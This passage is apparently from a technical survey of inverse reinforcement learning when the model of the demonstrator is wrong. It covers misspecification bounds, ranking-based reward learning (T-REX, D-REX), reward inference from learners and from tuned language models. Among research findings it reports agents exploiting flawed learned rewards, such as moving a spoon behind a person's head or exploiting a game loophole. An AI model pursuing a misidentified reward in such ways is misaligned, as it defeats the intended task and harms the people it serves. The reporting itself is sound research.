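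The model f is robust to g if every R_h that fits in this way is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stronger standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
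|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong β |

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can meet the weaker standard even when the demonstrator departs far from that model. Suppose a river road is worth 3 to the commuter, a motorway 2 and a back lane 0, and she takes them on 50%, 20% and 30% of mornings. Someone following the Boltzmann rule would take the motorway more often than the lane, so the model is wrong. The learner still correctly infers that the river road is best. But it also infers that the lane is better than the motorway, so if the river road floods, it will send her down the lane.

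A soft-optimal demonstrator also values keeping her options open, so her most frequent action may not be the best one, and the soft-optimal model tolerates fewer errors than the Boltzmann model.

Changing β from 0.5 to 0.1 more than doubled the inferred value of the river, but both values exceed the five extra minutes that the river road takes. The river road therefore ranks above the motorway under either value, which is all that robustness requires. The two values would lead to different rankings if the river road took ten minutes longer than the motorway, but Skalse and Abate's guarantees apply only to the environment in which the learner saw the behaviour.

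None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. The discount result holds for any behaviour model in which potential shaping leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, and the transition result holds for a similar class. Almost any sensible model belongs to both classes. Skalse and Abate found the discount result surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out afterwards which one a person used.

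### How a small error can do great damage

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount would lead to a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed. To prove it, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards with a STARC metric, because comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the river are numerically close but lead to opposite choices of road, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but lead to the same choice. To compute the metric, they take each reward and find the smallest version of it that differs only in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale the two versions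 to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank every policy identically and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

They prove that if the assumed discount differs at all from the true one, no bound below 0.5 on this scale is possible. The junction from the earlier example shows why. Suppose the commuter's only reward is again 1 for turning left towards the river road. Her discount is 0.91, but the learner assumes 0.90. The learner could then infer a reward of 181 for turning left and −200 for driving along the river. At the learner's discount, the left turn is worth 181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1, which fits her behaviour. At her discount, it is worth 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1, so turning right is better under the inferred reward.

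A smaller error in the discount doesn't help. If her discount were 0.901, rewards of 1,801 and −2,000 would have the same effect.

An error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect when the reward can depend on what happens after an action. Suppose the motorway is jammed on 11% of mornings and the learner assumes 10%. A reward of 900 for a jam and −100 for a clear run averages zero at the assumed rate, so the learner can add it to any reward that fits without changing the fit. At the true rate it averages 10, enough to make the motorway look far better than the river road.

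Even when the discount and the transition probabilities are correct, the demonstrator's behaviour may differ slightly from the model. Suppose the river road is worth 0.01 more to the commuter than the motorway. With β = 1 she takes it on 50.25% of mornings. If it were worth 0.01 less, she would take it on 49.75%. A habit that lowers her use of the river road by half a percentage point therefore makes a slight preference for it look like a slight preference for the motorway, which is the largest possible error on the STARC scale. Sampling error has the same effect, since it would take about 150,000 mornings to tell either case from indifference. Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness affects every behaviour model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models.

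These results show that bad cases exist but don't show how common they are. The rewards of 181 and −200 are strange, and a learner that preferred small rewards would not choose them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the bad cases. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount has no effect on which policies are best. But the set has to contain the demonstrator's true reward, and the learner can't confirm this from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious when using IRL to learn someone's preferences, examine the inferred reward carefully and combine it with other data.

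### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured error in the behaviour model as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's true policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

Hong and colleagues also found that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, badly mislead the learner. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an unknown number θ determines whether she likes high or low settings. The learner sees her choose 0.9 and infers that she likes high settings. But suppose that, when she likes low settings, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a point in a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes her behaviour overall, yet the best explanation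 of the one choice the learner saw is now that she likes low settings. Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any set of demonstrations when actions are continuous. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner recorded.

To exclude them, they assume that both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it doesn't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to choose vanilla. They then prove that

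E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ the inferred one and D the average KL divergence over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c is larger when the log-probabilities curve more sharply as the parameters change. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error, which reduces the bound on the typical error by about 30%.

If the demonstrator's discount differs from the assumed one, D is at most proportional to the difference. A similar bound holds for false beliefs about transitions. These bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, the upper bound on D is 4.4. For comparison, the divergence between the commuter's 73% and a coin toss is 0.11.

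Hong and colleagues used three small grid worlds to test whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to D. A distant goal carried an unknown reward above 1, a nearer waypoint carried a reward of 1, and lava trapped anyone who stepped into it. Moves slipped off course 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others gave too little weight to later rewards and stopped at the waypoint. In every grid, the reward error grew less than proportionally with D. D predicted this error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same mistake about slipping changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

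The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the behaviour of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines' power or had not finished training.

For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled the players as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal pilot. As the share of the imitation policy rose, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. However, increasing that share moves the model directly from the wrong one towards the right one, whereas a researcher revising a model of human behaviour may correct one bias and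 introduce another.

Skalse and Abate object that the theory behind these results measures reward error by the numerical distance they reject, and assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where it fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

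Strong log-concavity also implies that two different rewards can never produce the same behaviour, which rules out the ambiguity that made rewards of 181 and −200 possible at the junction. The experiments avoid this ambiguity too, because each has only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. They are good evidence that errors stay in proportion when the learner knows the form of the reward, but they don't test a learner that has to infer a reward for every state and action.

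### Why a wrong temperature does little harm

Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method of choosing demonstration environments, assuming that β is known. In an appendix, they relax this assumption and require only that some reward close to the demonstrator's true one explains her behaviour exactly in every environment on the list. The learner's extra loss is then at most the demonstrator's own shortfall, up to constant factors, but it remains however many demonstrations the learner sees.

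A wrong temperature, meaning a wrong value of β, fits this requirement well. Soft-optimal choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward. If the demonstrator's β is 1.2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers her reward multiplied by 1.2. All the trade-offs within the reward stay the same. The loss is at most

(β_true/β_assumed − 1)² · C,

where C depends on her reward and the environments. Consider a choice between two roads, one of which is worth 1 more than the other, when the learner assumes β = 1. The best possible value, including the bonus for randomness, is 1.313. If her β is 10% higher than assumed, copying her frequencies loses 0.001. At 20% the loss is 0.004, and at 40% it is 0.014, so doubling the mismatch makes the loss about four times as large.

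The commuter's river was worth 7 or 15 minutes depending on β only because the weight on minutes was fixed in advance. A learner that infers every weight from behaviour can rescale them all together when β changes, so the river's value in minutes stays the same.

This mild result agrees with the pessimistic ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models tolerate an error exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward close to her own. Villin and colleagues assume this condition holds. A demonstrator with a different β meets it, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the limits of their proof.

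A demonstrator with a false belief may behave in ways that no single reward close to her own can explain. The commuter who overestimates the motorway's travel time acts as if the river were worth 7 minutes to her, but where she knows the travel times, she acts as if it were worth nothing.

The two papers also measure harm differently. If the river road is worth 0.01 more to the commuter than the motorway and the learner infers the opposite, the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. But she loses only 0.01 per trip from the mistake, and this is the kind of loss Villin and colleagues measure. Their result is therefore more informative about how much she would lose from a mistake, while the STARC distance shows whether the learner has inferred her preferences correctly.

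### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A demonstrator's systematic mistakes can help the learner infer the reward if the learner's model of behaviour includes them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found, contrary to their expectation, that a learner with the correct model inferred the reward better from some kinds of irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour in all three of their test environments. They also proved that some irrational demonstrators can be more informative than rational ones by an arbitrarily large factor. A rational demonstrator may act identically under many rewards, in which case her behaviour can't distinguish them, while a short-sighted one may act differently under each.

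The walk to the café illustrates this. Suppose the learner knows that a doughnut is worth 6 and wants to find the value of the café. Someone who doesn't discount eats at the café whether it is worth 7 or 70, so the learner can infer only that its value is above 6. The learner can infer more from the woman who gives in at the shop. She passed up the nearer branch, so the café must be worth more than 10.5, and she didn't keep walking, so it must be worth less than 18.

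Difficult decisions can be informative for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people weigh one kind of mistake against another when they choose between two options without knowing all the facts. It proves that this trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that a learner can identify it exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For example, a doctor's decisions in borderline cases reveal much more about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment than her decisions to treat patients with unmistakable symptoms.

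Chan and colleagues find their result encouraging because it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. But the benefit depends on having the correct model. The café's range of 10.5 to 18 assumes the learner knows that k is 1. A learner that assumed k = 0.4 would put the value between 9.3 and 10.8, a narrower range that excludes the true value of 12.

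## Demonstrators who fall short or are still learning

A learner that knows how a demonstrator errs can correct for her errors. It can also learn to avoid them by comparing several imperfect attempts. Suppose a new delivery driver makes ten wrong turns on Monday, six on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. A learner that treats all three days as roughly what she wanted will conclude that she doesn't much mind wrong turns, and will make about six a day itself. If her manager ranks the days from worst to best, a learner may infer from the ranking that wrong turns are bad. It will then aim for none, even though she made some on all three days.

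### Learning a reward from a ranking

T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, turns this idea into an algorithm. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It starts from a set of recorded runs, ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives a reward to each state, and R(τ) is the total along a run τ. The network predicts that run j ranks above run i with probability

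P(j above i) = exp(R(τ_j)) / [exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))].

Training minimises the average of −log P over the pairs in which j ranks higher. For the driver, a reward of −1 per wrong turn gives a 95% probability that Wednesday ranks above Tuesday. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any unranked behaviour, gives 50% for every pair, so the ranking is evidence against it. This step is ordinary classification and needs no transition rule, planning or record of the demonstrator's actions. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well on the learned reward.

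Maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations likely, which ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some runs are better than others, and the best behaviour under that reward may lie outside the recorded range. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees the learner will do better than the average demonstration:

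J* − J_D > e + 2δ/(1 − γ).

Here J* is the best possible return, J_D is the average return of the demonstrations and δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The term e measures how far the learner's feature totals are from those of the best policy. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, the last term is 1, so the demonstrations have to fall short of the best return by more than 1 + e. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to surpass if the learned reward is equally accurate.

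A ranking can also reveal preferences that an expert's behaviour doesn't show. If the commuter always takes the river road, a ranking of trips on all three roads shows whether she would prefer the motorway or the back lane in a flood, which her record can't show.

### Results in games and control tasks

In the main tests, on Atari video games, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs and were ranked by their true scores. Twelve runs of a game give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers trained the reward network on 6,000 pairs of short clips cut from those runs. They hid the score display from the network. In a further test, crowd workers watched pairs of videos, and their judgements replaced the true ranking. The table gives the best of three training runs in each case.

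| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

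T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when given the true ranking, and in five when given the workers' ranking. GAIL, the adversarial method, beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders, even though its demonstrations all came from the best version of the program.

A learner can score highly even when its learned reward is wrong. On Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true scores of unseen runs poorly, but the learner still found a repeatable trick that appears in none of the demonstrations, which was to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. On Pong, the network learned to assign higher reward to longer games, regardless of who won.

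The control tasks scored simulated robots by how far they travelled. Each row in the next table uses a different set of demonstrations. The time-order column ranks the runs by when the demonstrating program produced them during its training, on the assumption that later runs are better.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | Trained on true reward |
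|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, poor | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah, fair | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| Half-cheetah, better | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, poor | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, fair | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, better | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, poor | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, fair | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

In the poorest demonstrations, the half-cheetah only crawled, and T-REX learned to crawl faster but not to run, which is better still. On the second set of ant demonstrations, T-REX did far worse than the best demonstration, and its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely there.

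Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on games recorded by human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human run on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse on Ms Pacman and scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, both are maze games with several objectives to balance.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Many sets of demonstrations are unranked, and some contain runs too similar to rank. D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum built on T-REX, creates its own ranking.

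1. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. It runs that policy with increasing noise, so that with probability ε the policy takes a random action instead of its own.
3. It ranks every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. It applies T-REX to these runs and trains a policy on the resulting reward.

If the clone drives smoothly and the noisy versions keep hitting the kerb, the learned reward will penalise hitting the kerb. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets no weight, because it doesn't help predict the ranking.

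The method works only if performance falls as noise rises. To argue that it does, the paper assumes that the clone picks the best action in a fraction q of states, and that each state has many possible actions but only one best action. If ε is the probability of taking a random action, the expected share of wrong actions is then 1 − q(1 − ε). With q = 0.6, this share rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% when every action is random.

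The argument fails when the clone is systematically wrong. Suppose the commuter always takes the slower of two roads by mistake. The clone copies her, and noise can only make it take the faster road more often. D-REX will then rank the faster trips lower and learn a reward that favours the slow road. Assuming that the demonstrator is better than random is therefore normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It rules out a demonstrator who consistently does the opposite of what she wants. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, and that D-REX treats all demonstrations as equally skilled.

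In tests on two control tasks and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, again counting the best of three training runs. Its return on half-cheetah was 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and its score on Seaquest was 801, compared with 720. Its score of 22,544 on Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game. On Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX, with a return of 2,700 compared with 2,072.

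A constant reward is enough to keep some agents alive and scoring, so the researchers also trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX beat this agent in every game except Pong, which is evidence that D-REX's rewards contained more than a bonus for survival.

### Features that accompany success

Extrapolation depends on the learner picking the right trend. Suppose the delivery driver also drove faster on her better days, averaging 30, 40 and 50 kilometres an hour from worst day to best. A reward for speed would explain her manager's ranking just as well as a penalty for wrong turns, but a learner that maximises that reward will drive as fast as the van can go.

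Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this kind of error in three simulated robot tasks. They generated runs by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, but used the true reward to label which of two runs was better. The reward network trained on 52,326 such pairs and had all the information it needed to represent the true reward. The table shows how often the network ranked new pairs correctly, and how often policies trained on each reward completed the task.

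| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Under the learned reward, the policy trained on that reward scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, for example 277 against 124 in the feeding task. Poor policy training therefore doesn't explain the failures.

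In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the network could rank runs well by how far forward the spoon still had to go, counting positions behind the mouth as negative distances. Under that reward, moving the spoon behind the person's head scores higher than feeding them. In the reaching task, the network correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm at the target, but the learner scored higher than either by folding the arm and then spinning it fast, a combination that appeared in none of the runs used to train the network.

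In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, that the network received. Removing them all greatly improved performance but raised accuracy on new pairs only slightly. In other experiments, accuracy on new pairs rose while the resulting policy got worse.

These results are compatible with the successes of T-REX and D-REX, but they limit what we can conclude from a reward's accuracy on held-out rankings. Those rankings come from the same range of behaviour as the training data, and a learner has to leave that range to surpass its demonstrators. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data and asking for new comparisons as the learner's behaviour changes.

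### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

A learner that knows who produced each run can try to estimate each demonstrator's skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all demonstrators share one true reward, but that each perceives it with their own bias and chooses with their own precision. If the true reward is θ·f(s,a) for known features f, demonstrator i behaves soft-optimally for (θ + b_i)·f(s,a) with bias b_i (ε_i in the paper) and precision β_i. A driver with a large bias consistently wants slightly the wrong thing, and one with a small β_i makes many random errors.

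The learner fits θ and every b_i and β_i together, by making the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. Each update of θ follows

Σ_i β_i (f̃_i − f̄_i),

where f̃_i is the demonstrator's average feature totals and f̄_i is what the current estimates predict for her. Careful drivers therefore influence the shared reward more than erratic ones.

The accompanying guarantee is that the true θ is among the values that maximise the likelihood, though not the only one. This guarantee is weak because, if nothing limits the biases, every θ fits equally well. Suppose one driver behaves as if the river were worth 3 and another as if it were worth 1. A true value of 2 with biases of 1 and −1 explains their behaviour, but so does a true value of 0 with biases of 3 and 1, or 10 with biases of −7 and −9.

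The answer then depends on where the algorithm starts and on any penalty for large biases. A penalty on squared biases would choose 2, the average. This is a good estimate if the drivers err in different directions, but if they all overestimate how long the motorway takes, the inferred reward includes that shared error. The likelihood alone does not determine the reward, but Beliaev and Pedarsani report that the method works well on simulated and human demonstrations, so its starting point and settings can be adequate in practice.

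### Declaring how bad each demonstrator may be

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the model of how people err and ask for a number instead. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit ε_k on how far her return falls short of the best possible return. A reward r is feasible if every demonstrator stays within her limit:

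max over d of r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k,

where d_k is her occupancy measure and d ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. Here the occupancy measures are scaled to sum to one. Rewards have to be non-negative and sum to one as well, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any limit by making all the rewards tiny.

If the declared limits are true, the feasible set always contains the true reward, and adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The paper also bounds the worst remaining error, measured by how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of optimal under any feasible reward. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has small limits.

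The error can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose a novice's declared limit on her shortfall is 3, and her true shortfall is also 3. Under some candidate reward, the driver who is best under the true reward beats her by 3.5, and another route beats that driver's by 2. The novice would then fall short by 5.5, which exceeds her limit, so the candidate is ruled out. The theorem requires the demonstrators' limits to rule out every badly wrong reward in roughly this way, so the declared limits must be close to the true shortfalls.

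Even when demonstrators cover every part of a task between them, their behaviour may not be enough to infer the reward. For example, a route might have two junctions, each with a main road and a shortcut. One driver takes only the first shortcut, another takes only the second, and both have the same limit. Swapping the labels "shortcut" and "main road" at both junctions turns each driver's record into the other's. So for every feasible reward that favours both shortcuts, another favours both main roads.

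Rewards that are the same everywhere are also feasible. To choose among the feasible rewards, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy known to be much worse, and pick the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms the baseline by the largest margin. In the two-junction example, the learner favours both shortcuts if the baseline takes neither, but a baseline that chooses at random doesn't help. The method therefore requires someone to supply the right baseline as well as the limits.

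The method did well when each demonstrator knew only part of a task. In a grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew the correct use of one portal and ignored the rest. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 under the inferred reward; with 20, it fell short by only 0.043. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators did the wrong thing at any given portal. Ranking would not help either, since the demonstrators are about equally good.

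A test with a small language model had the same design. Five simulated demonstrators each knew how to call one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. With one demonstrator, the learned score ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one wrong call 64% of the time. With all five, this rose to 75%. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

In practice, the limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Tightening them too far removes the guarantee, because the feasible set may then exclude the true reward.

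### A demonstrator who improves

When a demonstrator is learning, its runs can be ranked by when they happened. On half-cheetah, T-REX did about as well with this ranking as with the true one. But the ranking captures only that later runs are better, and the way the demonstrator's policy changes as it learns contains more information.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the demonstrator improves by entropy-regularised policy iteration. She works out the value of each action under her present policy π₁, including a bonus of α times the entropy of her choices, and then switches to

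π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Q₁ is that value and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs gives Q₁(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + c(s), with c(s) = α log Z(s). Her new policy therefore reveals how she valued each action under the old one, up to an unknown number for each state.

The reward follows from r(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − γE[V₁(s′)], where V₁(s′) is the value of the next state under π₁. This value is the average of Q₁ − α log π₁ over her old choices. Substituting the expression for Q₁ gives V₁(s) = c(s) − α·KL(π₁‖π₂), with the divergence taken over the choices in state s, and so

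r(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ·E[KL(π₁‖π₂) at s′] + c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

The last two terms are potential shaping, so two successive policies determine the reward up to shaping, just as a single soft-optimal policy does. When the demonstrator stops learning, the two policies are the same, so the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a soft-optimal demonstrator.

The divergence corrects for what the newcomer had not yet learned. Suppose turning right at a junction takes her to a motorway worth 2 to her. Turning left takes her to a river crossing, where she can choose a ferry worth 2 or a bridge worth 0. Let α be 1 and ignore discounting. In her first month she chooses at random everywhere. In her second, she takes the ferry on 88% of visits to the crossing but turns left on only 42% of mornings, because she still values the crossing based on her first month, when she took the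 ferry only half the time.

If an observer assumes that the demonstrator is already soft-optimal, and knows that the left turn and the bridge have no value of their own, the observer infers that the motorway is worth 2.43. The divergence at the crossing is 0.43, and including it brings the estimate back to 2.

The derivation requires the demonstrator to evaluate each policy exactly and then change it completely, but many learners adjust gradually. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi et al., 2020) assumes instead that the demonstrator moves her policy's parameters in the direction that raises her return fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this direction is the same weighted sum of the directions that raise each feature's total fastest. Each observed step then gives linear equations for the weights.

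For instance, suppose the commuter takes the river road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that road is worth 2 more than the motorway. Her return rises with z at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 50%. With a step size of 0.2, she raises z from 0 to 0.1, and p becomes 52.5%. An observer who knows the step size can divide 0.1 by 0.2 × 0.25 to recover the 2, but one who reads 52.5% as a settled soft-optimal choice with β = 1 concludes that the river road is worth only 0.1 more. If the step size is unknown, an observer can still infer from the steps how the features compare with one another. Ramponi and colleagues also extend the method to observers who have only data from the learning process, not the policies themselves.

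### A demonstrator who is still exploring

A new commuter may also choose a road just to find out what it is like. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, where someone chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. The commuter's choices can show how much better one road is than the others while she is exploring, but not once she has settled on it.

Suppose her enjoyment of a trip varies between 0 and 1, and every morning she takes the road with the higher value of

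average enjoyment so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where T is the number of mornings so far and n is how often she has taken that road. This is a standard exploration rule. The second term is a bonus for roads she has rarely tried. Since she always picks the road with the higher total, and taking it shrinks its bonus, the two totals stay close together.

After 1,000 mornings she has taken the river road 900 times and the motorway 100 times. The bonuses are 0.12 and 0.37, so the river road's average must be about 0.25 higher. If she had taken the motorway only 50 times, the difference would be about 0.41. An observer can estimate this difference from her choices alone, without knowing how much she enjoyed each drive. An observer who ignores the exploration and applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would estimate the difference as ln(900/100), or 2.2, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

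The estimate can't be more accurate than her own experience. If her enjoyment of a single trip typically varies by 0.3, her average for the motorway is typically off by 0.06 after 25 trips and by 0.03 after 100. A commuter who quickly gives up on the worse road enjoys her commute more, but an observer learns less from her about how much worse that road is.

### When a learning demonstrator reveals more than an expert

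Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compared simulated learners to simulated noisy experts whose policy stays fixed. Their simplest example has two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. When the outcome is pure chance, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her taste in fruit can't be inferred from her choices. A learner who tries one action and gets an apple will tend to repeat it if she likes apples and switch if she doesn't. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her if she likes apples and −1 if she doesn't, and β is 1. She then repeats the action with probability 73% in the first case and 27% in the second, so one repetition raises the probability that she likes apples from 50% to 73%.

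Watching a demonstrator learn can even let an observer distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Giles and Chan constructed four such rewards, which all lead a fixed expert to behave the same way, and simulated a learner who starts by valuing every action at zero. With β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the true reward. Jacq and colleagues' formula can't do this, because their demonstrator knows the exact value of every action under her current policy, and shaping changes all the values in a state by the same amount. A learner who has tried only some actions still values the rest at zero, so a bonus that applies to every action changes what she does next.

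A learner doesn't always reveal more than a fixed expert. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner revealed more at β = 2, but the expert revealed more at β = 10. In small random environments, a single run by the learner was less informative than one by the expert, but a series of the learner's runs was more informative because her changes in behaviour reflected many different experiences.

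To benefit from this, the observer has to model the learning. Giles and Chan tested observers with the wrong model in the grid, where each reward starts with a probability of 4%. When the observer treated the learner as a fixed expert, the probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 runs. Treating a fixed expert as a learner was about as bad. The early runs misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

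The observer didn't need exactly the right model of learning. The simulated learners differed in a setting λ, which controls how much they rely on the rewards that follow an action versus their existing estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% whichever λ it assumed between 0 and 0.8. The observer did know β and the general form of the learning rule, and anyone observing a person who is still learning would need another source for both.

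## A trained language model as the demonstrator

A developer who tunes a language model by reinforcement learning knows which reward the training used, so researchers can infer a reward from the tuned model's replies and compare it with the real one. They can't look up a person's reward to make the same check. They can also collect as many replies as they like and calculate the exact probability of each one under both the tuned model and its baseline. In a grid world, researchers usually program the demonstrator to follow the behaviour model they want to test. A language model is a harder case because training makes it follow any such rule only approximately.

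### Comparing the model before and after tuning

As the opening section showed, when the penalty for diverging from the baseline π₀ has weight λ, the best policy gives a reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ). Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

Papers on language models often write β for λ. The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so comparing the log-ratio of the two probabilities between replies shows how much more reward one received than another.

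For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one polite and one rude. The reward for the polite reply is higher by 1, λ is 0.5, and the baseline model is polite 5% of the time. The best policy is then polite 28% of the time. The first term of the formula is 0.5 × ln(28/5) = 0.86 for the polite reply and 0.5 × ln(72/95) = −0.14 for the rude one. These differ by 1, which matches the difference in reward. An observer who saw only the tuned model and assumed it was soft-optimal would conclude that the developer had given the rude reply a higher reward, because 72% of the replies are still rude.

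The derivation assumes that training found the best policy. If the developer stopped early, when the model was polite 15% of the time, the formula would give a difference of only 0.60. Training also scores only the replies that the model produces, so a reply that the baseline almost never gives may stay rare even if its reward is high, and the formula will then underestimate that reward. An observer who doesn't know λ can recover the reward only up to a scale factor.

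We also can't infer the constant for each prompt from the policy. If the developer had added ten points to the reward for every reply to a cooking question, the best policy would be the same, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. We can't infer the commuter's feelings about the weather for the same reason.

A reply's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, but a token's log-ratio isn't necessarily the reward for that token. With a baseline and no discounting, the soft-optimal formula that Wulfmeier and colleagues used for text becomes

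λ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = r(s,a) + v(s′) − v(s).

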